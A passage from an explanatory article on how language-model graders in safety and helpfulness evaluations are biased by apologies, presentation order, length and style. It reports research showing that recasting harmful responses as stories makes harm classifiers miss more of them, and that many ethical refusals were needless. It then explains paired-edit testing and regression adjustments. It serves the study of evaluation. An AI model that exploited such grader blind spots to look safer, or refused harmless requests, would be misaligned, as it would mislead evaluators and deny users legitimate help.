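| Mixtral 8x7B | 65% | +40 | +5 | −1 | −2 |
| Mistral Large | 68% | +39 | +1 | −12 | −1 |
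| Command R Plus | 62% | −2 | +1 | +13 | 0 |
| Command R | 62% | −49 | −8 | 0 | −1 |

(For position, a positive number means that the grader favoured the first response.)

Nine of the 11 graders strongly favoured the apologetic copy in the tie test. GPT-4 Turbo chose it almost every time, with a score of 97 (the abstract gives 98%). In the win-rate test, the largest effect was 15 points. The results probably differ because they, like reversal rates, depend on how close the paired responses are, and only the tie test pairs near-identical ones.

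Both numbers are useful, but they measure different things. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a later study of psychological safety, cites only the 98% figure. From that figure alone, a reader could easily conclude that apologies decide nearly every safety comparison, which the win-rate test contradicts.

Even the win-rate figures describe an extreme case, since the researchers added an apology to every response from one model. If one model apologised in 40% of its responses and another in 10%, and each apology had the same average effect as in the experiment, the first model would gain about 4 points (0.3 × 13) with GPT-4o as the grader. That could reverse the order of two models with similar scores, but it wouldn't make a dangerous model look safe.

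The inserted sentence resembled a complete refusal rather than a bare apology, so it is unclear whether the graders responded to the apology or the refusal.

Presentation order had the strongest effect in the win-rate test, moving results by up to 29 points, and most graders favoured the second response. Order is easier to deal with than apologies. An evaluator can present each pair in both orders and average the verdicts, as Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant did when they tested the other features, but this doesn't remove the effect of an apology, because the apology is part of the response in both orders.

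Wordiness changed win rates by no more than 2 points. In the tie test, the graders that reacted to wordiness mostly preferred the shorter version. This fits the evidence from helpfulness scores that many graders do not reward padding. The made-up authority lowered win rates by up to 8 points, and the closing offer of help made almost no difference.

The researchers also repeated identical comparisons to estimate how much the verdicts vary by chance. GPT-4 Turbo changed 5.7% of its verdicts and Mixtral 8x7B changed none, and no grader's win rates moved by more than 1 point. The larger apology effects are therefore well above this noise.

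Agreement with people did not predict resistance to apologies. Llama 3 70B had higher agreement than any other single grader but scored +66 on the tie test, while Command R Plus had among the lowest agreement and was barely affected by apologies. However, the human labels in this study are an imperfect standard, because the researchers encouraged annotators to choose the higher-quality response when two were equally safe but told the model graders to declare a tie. A model grader that followed its instructions would therefore have disagreed with some of the labels.

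Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant both work for Cohere, which develops Command R and Command R Plus. Command R Plus was the most resistant grader overall, but Command R had a strong bias *against* apologies, so not all the results favour the company. A grader that declares ties too often would also do well on the tie test.

The study shows that a capable model can have a large apology bias and still agree with people about as often as competing models do. A panel of three graders reduced the bias without eliminating it. The newest of the 11 graders dates from July 2024, so the study's percentages are weak evidence about graders in use today.

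### Response style and missed harm

In many safety evaluations, a grader labels each response as harmful or safe rather than comparing responses, and the evaluator reports the share labeled harmful. Style can affect these labels too. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested four open models built for this task on 100 responses, half of them harmful. Another language model rewrote each response as a bulleted list, as a news report and as a story. People who had not seen the original labels then labeled the rewritten versions, and their labels matched the originals in 99–100% of cases.

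The story versions caused the most trouble:

| Grader | Harmful responses missed, original | As a story | Safe responses flagged, original | As a story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |

The first three graders missed more harmful responses and also flagged fewer safe ones, so they seem to have become more lenient towards stories in general. Llama Guard 3 became slightly stricter. The sample is small. Each harmful response accounts for 2 percentage points, so WildGuard's increase comes from only five responses. The human labels were only "harmful" or "safe", so a response could have become less dangerous and still kept its label if turning instructions into a story removed some practical detail.

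The other styles had smaller effects. All four graders became slightly more accurate with bulleted lists. The HarmBench classifier's rate of missed harm doubled to 24% with news reports, while the other graders changed little.

A comparison between two models shows why this matters. Suppose that both give harmful responses 20% of the time, but one writes plainly and the other tells stories. With the HarmBench classifier's error rates, the measured harm rates would be:

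$$\text{Plain: } 0.20 \times 0.88 + 0.80 \times 0.22 = 35.2\%$$

$$\text{Stories: } 0.20 \times 0.64 + 0.80 \times 0.14 = 24.0\%$$

The storyteller looks much safer, although the two models are equally harmful. The grader also overstates both models' harm rates, because it flags many safe responses. Evaluators can correct a harm rate for known grader errors, but a correction based on the plain responses would be wrong for the stories.

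In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested eight newer safety graders. Style barely affected most graders' scores, but a few graders had specific weaknesses. A rubric limited to content greatly reduced the largest of these.

### Graders agree on refusals more than on safety

A grader that ignores tone may still measure the wrong thing, because "safe" can mean several things. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) separated some of these meanings by asking six model graders, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, six yes-or-no questions about each response. The questions were whether the model refused, whether the response was safe, whether it was helpful, whether it explained the model's decision, whether it included warnings, and whether it took account of cultural cues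 in the prompt.

In the study, GPT-4o mini answered two groups of prompts. The first contained 300 requests for advice in regulated fields such as finance, or for automated decisions such as whom to hire. The second contained 56 requests related to violence, self-harm, crime and similar dangers.

The researchers measured agreement between graders in two ways. Raw agreement is the share of verdicts on which a pair of graders match. Krippendorff's alpha adjusts for the agreement that chance would produce, given how common each verdict is. It is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. These are the results in English:

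| Question | Violence and crime, raw | Violence and crime, alpha | Advice and decisions, raw | Advice and decisions, alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 95.5% | 0.90 | 99.8% | 0.40 |
| Helpfulness | 90.2% | 0.78 | 90.1% | 0.19 |
| Safety | 92.0% | 0.60 | 73.8% | −0.04 |
| Warnings | 80.6% | 0.52 | 82.2% | 0.13 |
| Explanation | 77.2% | 0.52 | 77.1% | 0.54 |
| Cultural sensitivity | 53.8% | 0.03 | 85.4% | 0.19 |

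For violence and crime, the graders agreed closely on which responses were refusals and fairly well on which were safe. For advice and decisions, their agreement on safety was no better than chance, even though pairs of graders gave the same verdict 73.8% of the time.

A simplified example shows how both figures can be true. Suppose five graders call every response safe, and a sixth calls 75% of them unsafe. Two graders picked at random will agree 75% of the time, but only because five of the six always answer "safe". Alpha is −0.14 because the graders don't agree at all about *which* responses are unsafe.

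In the study, Claude Haiku 4.5 marked most of the advice responses as unsafe, with the explanation that a language model shouldn't give such advice in regulated fields. The other graders marked most of them as safe. This is a disagreement about the construct, and both positions are defensible. An evaluator who asks only whether a response is "safe" leaves the definition to the grader, so changing the grader can change the result.

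Grading also varied by language. Vishnubhotla and colleagues translated the prompts and responses into five other languages. For violence and crime, agreement between graders on safety ranged from an alpha of 0.61 in French to 0.42 in Telugu. The researchers also read some of Gemini 2.5 Flash's explanations and found that it had rated one Hindi response unsafe for lacking warnings but rated the English original safe, though that lacked them too. In general, the model was better at recognising appropriate content than at detecting omissions. Zhu found a similar weakness in a grader that gave science answers credit for claims they did not contain.

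To test the effect of style, the researchers had GPT-4o mini rewrite each advice response in ten ways, for example more formally, more briefly or with the verdict at the end. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave matching safety verdicts 77.9% of the time across these versions, with an alpha of 0.34. GPT-4o mini's verdicts matched 98.9% of the time, but its alpha was only 0.13. It called nearly everything safe, so its verdicts would have matched almost as often by chance.

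Some of these changed verdicts may be correct. Two of the ten rewrites made the response's recommendation stronger or more cautious. A cautious financial recommendation could do less damage than a confident one, so a grader might reasonably judge them differently. The study had no human labels for the rewritten responses, so it can't distinguish correct changes from errors.

*Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) found a similar pattern in translations and summaries of court material. Three graders agreed almost perfectly on refusals (chance-corrected agreement of about 0.98) and less closely on disclaimers (0.75–0.80). They could not consistently identify sanitised text, where the model had done the task but toned down the content.

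Counting refusals is attractive because graders can recognise them reliably, but a high refusal rate is evidence of harmlessness only if the refused requests were dangerous.

### Whose rating of a refusal measures harmlessness?

Users and model graders disagree sharply about refusals. *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025) analysed 49,938 pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena and the users' votes on them. A trained classifier, about 88% accurate, identified ethical refusals (the model cites harm, law or morality) and technical refusals (the model lacks the information or ability). GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B then judged the same pairs.

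| Outcome | Users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical refusals: won | 8% | 31% | 27% |
| Ethical refusals: lost | 51% | 50% | 58% |
| Ethical refusals: tied | 41% | 19% | 15% |
| Ethical refusals: won, leaving out ties | 14% | 38% | 32% |
| Technical refusals: won, leaving out ties | 26% | 31% | 27% |
| Ordinary answers: won, leaving out ties | 52% | 51% | 52% |

Ethical refusals won almost four times as often with GPT-4o as with users. Part of this gap arose because users declared a tie in many cases where GPT-4o picked the refusal, although both rejected ethical refusals about equally often. When ties are excluded, GPT-4o still favoured ethical refusals nearly three times as often as users did. The gap was much smaller for technical refusals, so GPT-4o was not simply more tolerant of unhelpful answers.

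Pasch calls this difference a "moderation bias" and suggests that safety training taught the graders to value ethical refusals. This explanation is plausible, but the study did not test it. Pasch declines to say whether the users or the graders were right.

Neither rating is the right measure of harmlessness, because users voted for the response they preferred, model graders were told to choose the better answer, and nobody asked either group which response was safer. A user who wants help with a crime has a reason to dislike a refusal, and the potential victim has no vote. Model graders have no such stake, but they may reward ethical language even when there was no harm to prevent.

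That second possibility matters because many refusals were probably unnecessary. In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025), an earlier analysis of the same votes, an automated moderation filter did not flag 70% of the prompts that received ethical refusals. Many of these prompts asked for jokes, ways to cheat in video games, or similar things. The filter can miss dangerous requests, so the true share of needless refusals could be lower. Users were somewhat more accepting when the filter did flag the prompt, with refusals winning 11% of comparisons, versus 7% for unflagged prompts.

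If a request is harmless, a harmlessness grader should declare a tie between a refusal and a good answer, because they are equally harmless, and a helpfulness grader should choose the answer. If the request is dangerous, the refusal is safer, however much the user dislikes it. A harmlessness grader therefore has to judge whether help with the request could cause harm and whether the response provides that help, and the tone of the refusal is irrelevant to both questions.

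Tone does affect users, though. Pasch found that users preferred longer ethical refusals, with a one-standard-deviation increase in length associated with a win rate 9 points higher. Longer refusals may contain reasons or useful alternatives, so this preference could reflect helpfulness as well as tone.

Other measures of user reaction have the same limit. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) compared conversations in which a model refused a risky request with similar conversations in which it answered. In seven of the 13 combinations of model and dataset with enough data, refusals made users significantly less likely to send another message, by 3 to 17 percentage points. A company may need to know whether users keep typing, but that isn't evidence about whether the answer was dangerous. In an experiment in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), users were more satisfied with made-up answers than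 with refusals. Explaining a refusal raised satisfaction with it from 1.23 to 1.91.

Asking people directly about ethics may not solve the problem. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) had users rate how ethically appropriate a chatbot's responses were. The way the chatbot responded, for example by complying fully or refusing, accounted for about 22% of the variance in these ratings, while the user's intent accounted for 0.04%. Intent could still matter if malicious requests raised the ratings of refusals and lowered those of compliance, because the two effects would cancel out on average. But an evaluator who averages such ratings across dangerous and harmless requests will learn mainly which kinds of response people like.

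## Testing a grader with paired edits

An evaluator can learn what a grader responds to by changing one known feature of a response and having the grader score both versions, which together are called a paired edit. If the verdict changes more often than random variation would explain, the edit is the likely cause. Stanford AIMS Lab calls this an intervention because the evaluator changes one variable and holds the others fixed, instead of looking for correlations in existing responses.

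The tie test for apologies was a test of this kind, but it used only edits that should not change the verdict. A grader that notices no edits at all can do well on such a test, so the evaluator also needs edits that should change the verdict.

### The procedure

1. Choose responses similar to those that the grader will score in the real evaluation.
2. Make two kinds of edit. Some preserve the construct, for example by reordering clauses, and others change it, for example by deleting a warranted hedge.
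3. Show each pair of versions to several people in random order, without revealing which is the original, what the edit was for or what the grader decided. Ask whether the versions differ on the construct, and in which direction. Drop the kinds of edit on which people disagree.
4. Have the grader score the unedited responses at least twice to measure its noise floor.
5. Have it score the edited versions with the same instructions and settings.
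6. Count the changed verdicts separately for each kind of edit, and compare both counts with the noise floor.

Suppose the construct is honesty and a response says, "In adults with migraine, the drug may reduce pain." Moving "in adults with migraine" to the end doesn't change how honest the response is. Replacing "may reduce" with "reduces" makes it less honest if the evidence is weak. The size of an edit doesn't determine whether it changes honesty, since deleting one word can make a claim dishonest and rewriting a whole paragraph can leave it just as honest.

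Step 3 needs people because a model may miss the edits that the test is for. Chen and colleagues first used a model to check whether each edit had made a claim stronger. It rejected 12 out of 12 edits that had, and each time its output mentioned the change but described it as unimportant. If they had kept this filter, the test would have contained only edits that models can already detect, and model graders would have looked better than they are.

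If the grader compares two different responses, the evaluator should edit the better response in some pairs and the worse one in others. A feature that the grader dislikes can cause a mistake only when it appears in the better response, so editing only the worse responses can make the bias look like an improvement. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* reports a dislike of citations in typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. Adding an invented citation to the worse response raised the median model's accuracy from 66% to 81%, while adding one to the better response lowered it to 41%.

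### Invariance and construct sensitivity

Two numbers summarise the results. Let $J(x)$ be the grader's verdict on response $x$, and let $T$ be an edit that turns $x$ into $Tx$. Invariance is the share of construct-preserving edits after which the verdict stays the same:

$$S = \Pr\left[J(Tx) = J(x) \mid T \text{ preserves the construct}\right]$$

Construct sensitivity is the share of construct-changing edits after which the verdict changes:

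$$R = \Pr\left[J(Tx) \neq J(x) \mid T \text{ changes the construct}\right]$$

A perfect grader has $(S, R) = (1, 1)$. A grader that gives every response the same verdict scores $(1, 0)$, because neither irrelevant nor relevant edits change its verdict. A grader that changes its verdict after any edit scores $(0, 1)$. Chen and colleagues prove that every combination of $S$ and $R$ is possible, so a grader shown to ignore length, formatting and tone could still ignore any share of the relevant edits.

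A simple average of $S$ and $R$ gives both of these useless graders 0.5. Putting more weight on invariance makes this worse, since with a weight of 0.8 the grader that never changes its verdict scores 0.8. The harmonic mean is zero for both, so Chen and colleagues' claim that no single number can separate valid graders from broken ones is too strong. But the harmonic mean gives the same score to a grader at (0.95, 0.35), which misses most real changes, and one at (0.35, 0.95), which reacts to nearly everything. The first might need a more detailed rubric and the second a stricter one, so an evaluator needs both numbers to know what to fix.

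Chen and colleagues believe they are the first to measure the second number for graders, but an earlier study came close. Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, collected 1,884 edits that damaged an answer and 516 that should not affect its score. People vetted every damaging edit. The error columns below give the share of damaged answers that the grader marked down.

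| Grader and method | Score unchanged after harmless edits | Writing errors | Factual errors | Ignored instructions | Reasoning errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, no rubric | 71% | 43% | 46% | 43% | 75% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, rubric | 96% | 15% | 27% | 20% | 67% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, reference answer | 63% | 74% | 89% | 51% | 96% |
| Llama 3 70B, reference answer | 13% | 97% | 99% | 95% | 95% |

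(With a reference answer, "marked down" means that the answer did not get a perfect score, and "unchanged" means that it did.)

With a rubric, GPT-4 Turbo looked much more dependable on harmless edits but caught fewer errors of every kind. One likely reason is the rubric's three-point scale, which leaves no room for a small deduction. Extending the scale to five points helped slightly. Llama 3 70B is a real grader close to the (0, 1) corner. It caught nearly every error by withholding a perfect score from almost every answer, including 87% of those with harmless edits.

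### The noise floor

Some verdicts change even without an edit. Setting a model's temperature to zero, which makes it choose the most probable next word each time, should prevent this. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) tested four graders at temperature zero on a single cloud platform, with ten runs on identical inputs. Between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts flipped, depending on the grader and benchmark. The flips were concentrated in close calls. Gemini 2.5 Pro's flip rate was about 5% overall, but about 40% among the comparisons where its verdict varied at all.

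A test built from close calls will therefore have a high noise floor, so the evaluator has to measure the noise floor on the same responses as the test. The evaluator also has to use the same format. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the steadiest of Ayyagari's graders when it chose between two responses, but when Chen and colleagues asked it for a numerical grade, it repeated its exact grade on the same item only 41% of the time.

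The simplest correction is to subtract the noise floor from the share of verdicts that changed after an edit. This can slightly understate the effect of the edit, because chance sometimes reverses a change that the edit caused. Suppose chance alone changes 10 verdicts in 100 and the edit changes 20. On average, chance undoes 2 of those 20 and changes 8 of the other 80. The evaluator sees 18 + 8 = 26 changes and subtracts 10, which leaves 16 instead of 20.

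Failing to subtract the noise floor can reverse a comparison between graders. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, the median typed decision model kept its verdict more often than the median 2026 language model in eight of eleven bias tests. With the noise floor subtracted, it was ahead in only three. The typed models had looked robust mainly because they rarely change a verdict by chance.

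Repeating the grading and taking the majority verdict reduces the noise. Ayyagari recommends at least five runs. Yagubyan found that it took 11 runs for the majority to match the 50-run verdict with 95% probability, and 15 on the least stable questions, although those were deliberately close comparisons.

### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator wants to test a grader that labels responses "honest" or "misleading". The evaluator starts with 200 responses, half of them honest. A construct-preserving edit polishes the prose of each one. A construct-changing edit adds an overclaim to each honest response and removes one from each misleading response, so that the correct label reverses every time. People confirm both sets of edits. The results are as follows:

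| What the grader sees the second time | Pairs | Labels changed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same response again | 200 | 2 | 1% |
| A polished version | 200 | 12 | 6% |
| A version with the opposite correct label | 200 | 70 | 35% |

Invariance is $S = 188/200 = 0.94$ (95% interval about 0.90 to 0.97) and construct sensitivity is $R = 70/200 = 0.35$ (about 0.29 to 0.42), with both intervals based on 200 independent pairs. The grader responds to honesty, since it changed far more labels after the edits that changed honesty than after the polishing, but it missed 65% of the changes in honesty.

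An invariance of 0.94 sounds reassuring, but it doesn't show which way the 12 labels moved. Suppose 11 of them changed from "misleading" to "honest" after polishing, and one changed the other way. If polishing had no effect, the labels on the two versions would differ only by chance, and either direction would be equally likely. The probability of a split at least as lopsided as 11 to 1 would then be

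$$p = 2 \times \frac{\binom{12}{11} + \binom{12}{12}}{2^{12}} = \frac{26}{4096} \approx 0.006$$

This is good evidence that the grader favours polished prose. Polishing raised the share of responses labelled honest by a net 10 in 200, or 5 percentage points, so if two equally honest models differed only in polish, the more polished one would seem 5 points more honest. If the 12 changes had split evenly, $S$ would still be 0.94, but neither model would gain an advantage. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) uses a similar two-sided test to check whether noise, such as typing errors, makes graders see bias in a text more often than it makes them overlook it.

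The direction of the 70 other changes matters too, because $R$ counts any changed verdict, including one that moves the wrong way. On a two-label scale with confirmed edits, a verdict can move the wrong way only if the grader labeled the original incorrectly. If 10 of the 70 changes went the wrong way, only the other 60 would have ended in the correct label.

The intervals and the p-value assume that the pairs are independent. If an evaluator makes several edits to one response, the results for those edits will tend to be similar, and the evaluator should calculate the intervals by resampling whole responses instead of single edits.

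### Seven graders that missed most real changes

Chen and colleagues applied the full procedure to claims about scientific findings. The construct was whether a claim goes further than its evidence, which is close to the part of honesty that concerns stated certainty. A claim can overreach by becoming wider, so that it covers more people or situations, or by becoming stronger, so that it expresses more commitment. For example, "may reduce pain in adults with migraine" could be widened to "may reduce pain in anyone with headaches" or strengthened to "reduces pain in adults with migraine". The researchers used four kinds of widening edit, three kinds of strengthening edit, and five kinds meant to leave the claim unchanged.

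One family of models wrote the edits, another checked them for stray changes, and a third did the grading. Three people then independently labelled all 478 pairs. On average, two of them agreed on 85.2% of the pairs. The majority confirmed the intended direction for 246 of the 288 construct-changing edits and 96 of the 190 construct-preserving ones.

Most of the losses came from the two kinds of edit that made a sentence longer. Chen and colleagues had decided in advance to drop any kind on which agreement fell below 75%. Agreement was 68.9% for padding and 40.4% for elaboration, which adds a clause renaming something already in the sentence. Part of the problem was that the model padded sentences with phrases like "as is often observed", which assert something new. In a first batch of 46 pairs, the majority judged that padding had changed the claim in 67.4%. An automatic filter for such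 phrases reduced this to 10.9%.

The three people still disagreed, because one of them thought that describing a thing more precisely changes what the sentence claims about it, and the other two almost never thought so. The invariance figures below therefore cover only formatting, formality and word order. They provide no evidence on whether these graders ignore length.

Chen and colleagues converted each grader's numerical grades into verdicts with a cut-off. A cut-off that excludes small differences in grade raises $S$ and lowers $R$, so comparing graders at arbitrary cut-offs could make the worse one look more sensitive. They therefore chose a cut-off for each grader that kept $S$ at 0.90 or higher.

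| Grader | $S$ | $R$ | $R$ for wider claims | $R$ for stronger claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.917 | 0.561 | 0.629 | 0.500 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 0.906 | 0.447 | 0.474 | 0.423 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.968 | 0.408 | 0.474 | 0.349 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 0.958 | 0.309 | 0.405 | 0.223 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.906 | 0.245 | 0.362 | 0.140 |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 0.979 | 0.168 | 0.239 | 0.107 |
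| Llama 4 Scout | 0.979 | 0.093 | 0.095 | 0.092 |
| Average | 0.945 | 0.319 | 0.383 | 0.262 |

Even the most sensitive grader missed 44% of the real changes. Random variation doesn't explain much of its lead, because its verdict changed after only 8.3% of the construct-preserving edits, and that figure includes random changes. The ranking is less certain than it looks in the table, though, because the two graders with the lowest sensitivity also have the highest invariance and might have caught more changes with a less strict cut-off.

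All seven graders detected wider claims more often than stronger ones. The average gap was 0.121 (95% interval 0.052 to 0.189), but Llama 4 Scout's was only 0.003. Chen and colleagues had predicted a gap of 0.33 and said that a gap below 0.10 would refute the idea, so the result supports it by a small margin.

The two kinds of overreach also overlap in how often graders noticed them. Graders noticed a change from "some" to "all" 44.5% of the time and a deleted hedge only 21.0%. But they noticed a deleted condition, which counts as strengthening, 37.9% of the time, more often than two of the four widening edits. A different grouping of the edits, which Chen and colleagues tried after seeing the results, accounted for more of the variation than the original one (50% versus 40%).

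The result for deleted hedges is the most worrying for anyone scoring honesty. A model that drops warranted hedges overstates its confidence, and on average these graders would miss this about four times out of five.

The abstract also says that telling a model to be accurate makes its claims narrower but stronger, but the results section lists the experiment on this as not yet run, so the claim is a prediction. The study covers four domains but reports only pooled results, and most of the graders are small, inexpensive models.

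Graders are much better at noticing obvious changes. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* tests this by replacing the reasoning in the better of two responses with absurd reasoning while keeping its correct final answer. In one example, the calculation of a magazine's price involves unicorn horns. Five language models from 2026 changed their verdict in 89–97% of these cases. They were newer than most of Chen and colleagues' graders, but the edits were far more obvious. A value of $R$ means little unless the evaluator says which edits it covers, and those edits should be about as subtle as the differences between the models under evaluation.

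### Labels that a grader can match without reading the content

If graders miss so much, why do they agree so well with standard test sets? Chen and colleagues' second finding offers a partial answer. They trained simple predictors that saw only the surface form of responses: the length, counts of punctuation, digits and hedges, or short strings of characters. They then checked how well these predictors reproduced the labels in five public datasets. Four of the datasets consist of paired responses, for which guessing would be right 50% of the time:

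| Dataset | Labels reproduced from surface form |
|---|---|
| MT-Bench, human votes | 67.4% |
| RewardBench | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | 62.4% |
| RM-Bench | 54.7% |

The fifth, HelpSteer2, has ratings of single responses, and the predictors did little better than chance on it.

An evaluator who finds that a grader matches 67% of the votes on MT-Bench has therefore learned almost nothing about whether the grader uses the content. Agreement of 80% would be better evidence, but it should be compared with 67%, not 50%. Chen and colleagues suggest reporting how far the best surface predictor falls below the rate at which people agree with one another. If that gap is close to zero, an evaluator can't use the dataset to distinguish a good grader from one that relies only on presentation.

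RewardBench's length limit, described earlier, reversed the bias it was meant to remove, so the shorter response is correct in 59.7% of pairs. The limit can't have held everywhere, because the correct response is still longer in the other 40.3%. RM-Bench came closest to chance with a different method. It wrote every response in three styles and compared all the combinations, so style varies but rarely reveals which response is correct.

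Short strings of characters carry some content, so the predictors had some access to it. If a surface predictor reproduces 62% of the labels and a grader has 90% agreement with them, part of that agreement doesn't require reading the content, but the grader may not have used the same shortcuts.

Chen and colleagues also say the problem is far more visible when the predictor sees both responses in a pair instead of one at a time, but this impression comes largely from comparing two different scales. After correction for chance, the predictors' agreement with MT-Bench was 0.30 for single responses and 0.35 for pairs, while their agreement with RewardBench fell from 0.30 to 0.25.

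### When a rewrite changes more than it should

Paired edits avoid the problem of unreliable labels, but only if each edit changes nothing except the intended feature. Language models can make these edits cheaply, but they tend to make other corrections too. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4o corrected typing errors almost every time it rewrote a text, even when they told it to change nothing else. If a grader penalizes typing errors, the difference in score between an original and its rewrite will combine the effect of the correction with the effect of the intended edit.

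Their solution, which Bharadwaj and colleagues later used too, is to rewrite twice. The first rewrite removes the feature and the second restores it. The evaluator then ignores the original and compares the two rewrites, which have both been through the same tidying. To see why this works, suppose that a response with some feature gets the score $q + a + e_0$, where $a$ is the effect of the feature, $e_0$ is the effect of incidental properties such as typing errors, and $q$ is everything else. The scores are:

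| Version | Feature | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Present | $q + a + e_0$ |
| First rewrite | Removed | $q + e_1$ |
| Second rewrite | Restored | $q + a + e_2$ |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives $a + e_0 - e_1$, which is a wrong estimate of $a$ whenever rewriting changes the incidental properties. Comparing the two rewrites gives $a + e_2 - e_1$, which averages to $a$ if $e_1$ and $e_2$ are equal on average. If a response starts without the feature, the evaluator adds it and then removes it, and again subtracts the score of the rewrite without the feature from the score of the rewrite with it.

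Reber and colleagues tested the method on whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should not affect its score. They added typing errors only to reviews that started with a vowel. In one case, the reward model scored the original at −7.6. When GPT-4o changed the opening, it also fixed the errors, and the score rose to −5.6. When it changed the opening back, the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points, while comparing the two rewrites correctly shows no effect. Across the dataset, the single-rewrite estimate became less accurate as the researchers added more typing errors, but the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

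On real reward models, the double-rewrite method gave much smaller estimates of the effect of length than a simple comparison of longer and shorter responses did. One of these models was designed to fix several biases of another, including a preference for longer responses. The simple comparison made the improvement look larger than the double-rewrite method did.

The cancellation assumes that incidental changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that they affect the score equally whether or not the feature is present. Length edits can easily violate the first assumption. If a model adds facts when it lengthens an answer and deletes them when it shortens one, only the long versions will contain the extra facts. Rewriting twice then can't separate length from content, and the method would count the value of the extra facts as length bias.

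RATE therefore doesn't replace the human check in step 3. Reber and colleagues acknowledge that judging a rewrite's quality is subjective, and their method estimates an average effect without identifying which individual rewrites went wrong. An evaluator who uses RATE should show people the two rewrites side by side, since the method compares the grader's scores for those two versions.

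## Estimating the effect of style and adjusting scores for it

Paired edits measure how a grader responds to a feature, but they don't correct the scores it has already given. An evaluator can adjust those scores using regression, a statistical method that estimates how much each of several factors contributes to an outcome. The evaluator estimates how strongly style affects the verdicts, then calculates what the result would have been if the competing responses had matched in style.

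### Adding a style term to a comparison

Suppose graders have compared responses from many AI models in pairs. The usual way to turn their verdicts into a ranking is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength $\beta$. The chance that A beats B depends on the difference between their strengths:

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \sigma(\beta_A - \beta_B), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

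The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 1 gives 73%. The number inside the brackets is the log-odds, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of winning to the chance of losing.

To control for style, the evaluator adds another term:

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \sigma(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma d)$$

Here $d$ is the difference in style, such as how much longer A's response is, and the coefficient $\gamma$ is the effect of that difference on the log-odds. The procedure has three steps:

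1. Measure $d$ for every comparison.
2. Find the strengths and the value of $\gamma$ that together make the recorded verdicts most probable.
3. Set $d$ to zero and recalculate each win rate.

The regression includes a separate strength parameter for each model, so $\gamma$ depends mostly on how the difference in length between the same models' responses varies across questions. This largely removes the tendency of more capable models to write more, which is one of the three connections between length and scores described earlier. It doesn't separate the other two, so $\gamma$ includes any reward for useful content in the extra words as well as any reward for length alone.

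For example, suppose A wins 58% of its comparisons with B, $\gamma$ is 0.5, and A's responses are always longer than B's by $d = 0.8$. Since $d$ never varies between these two models, $\gamma$ must be estimated from comparisons involving other models. The log-odds of A winning are $\ln(0.58/0.42) = 0.323$, and length contributes $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$. Subtracting that contribution leaves log-odds of −0.077, so A's adjusted win rate is 48%.

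That result assumes that the whole effect of length is irrelevant to the construct. If half of it reflects useful content, the evaluator should deduct only 0.2, and A still wins:

| Share of the length effect that reflects useful content | Deduction from the log-odds | A's adjusted win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 48% |
| Half | 0.2 | 53% |
| All | 0 | 58% |

A stays ahead as long as the share is above about 19%. An evaluator can't estimate the share from the verdicts alone, because the regression uses only each response's length, not what the extra words contain. Paired edits can help. If padding that adds no content has a coefficient of 0.25, about half of the 0.5 is irrelevant. But the evaluator still has to decide what counts as padding, since a second example in an explanation could be useful to a beginner and padding to an expert. The adjusted win rate therefore depends on the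 definition of helpfulness as well as on the data.

### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval, an automated benchmark, was an early and influential use of this method. For each of its 805 instructions, GPT-4 Turbo compared a model's answer with a baseline answer, also from GPT-4 Turbo, and gave a probability that the model's answer was better. The model's win rate was the average of these probabilities.

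Developers could raise a model's win rate against the baseline just by asking it for longer answers. The baseline model has a win rate of 50% against itself by definition. Its win rate fell to 22.9% when it was told to be concise and rose to 64.3% when it was told to give as much detail as possible.

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length. Their regression for model $m$ against baseline $b$ on instruction $x$ has three terms:

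$$P = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_m \tanh\!\left(\tfrac{L_m - L_b}{s}\right)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\delta_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

The length term applies tanh to the difference in length divided by its standard deviation $s$. Because tanh levels off, an answer that is already much longer than the baseline's gains little from extra length. The instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder for the baseline than others. Dubois and colleagues estimated a separate length coefficient $\phi_m$ for each model, then set the length term to zero and averaged the resulting probabilities over all instructions.

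The adjusted win rates were much harder to raise by changing the prompt:

| Model | Win rate | Concise prompt | Standard prompt | Detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
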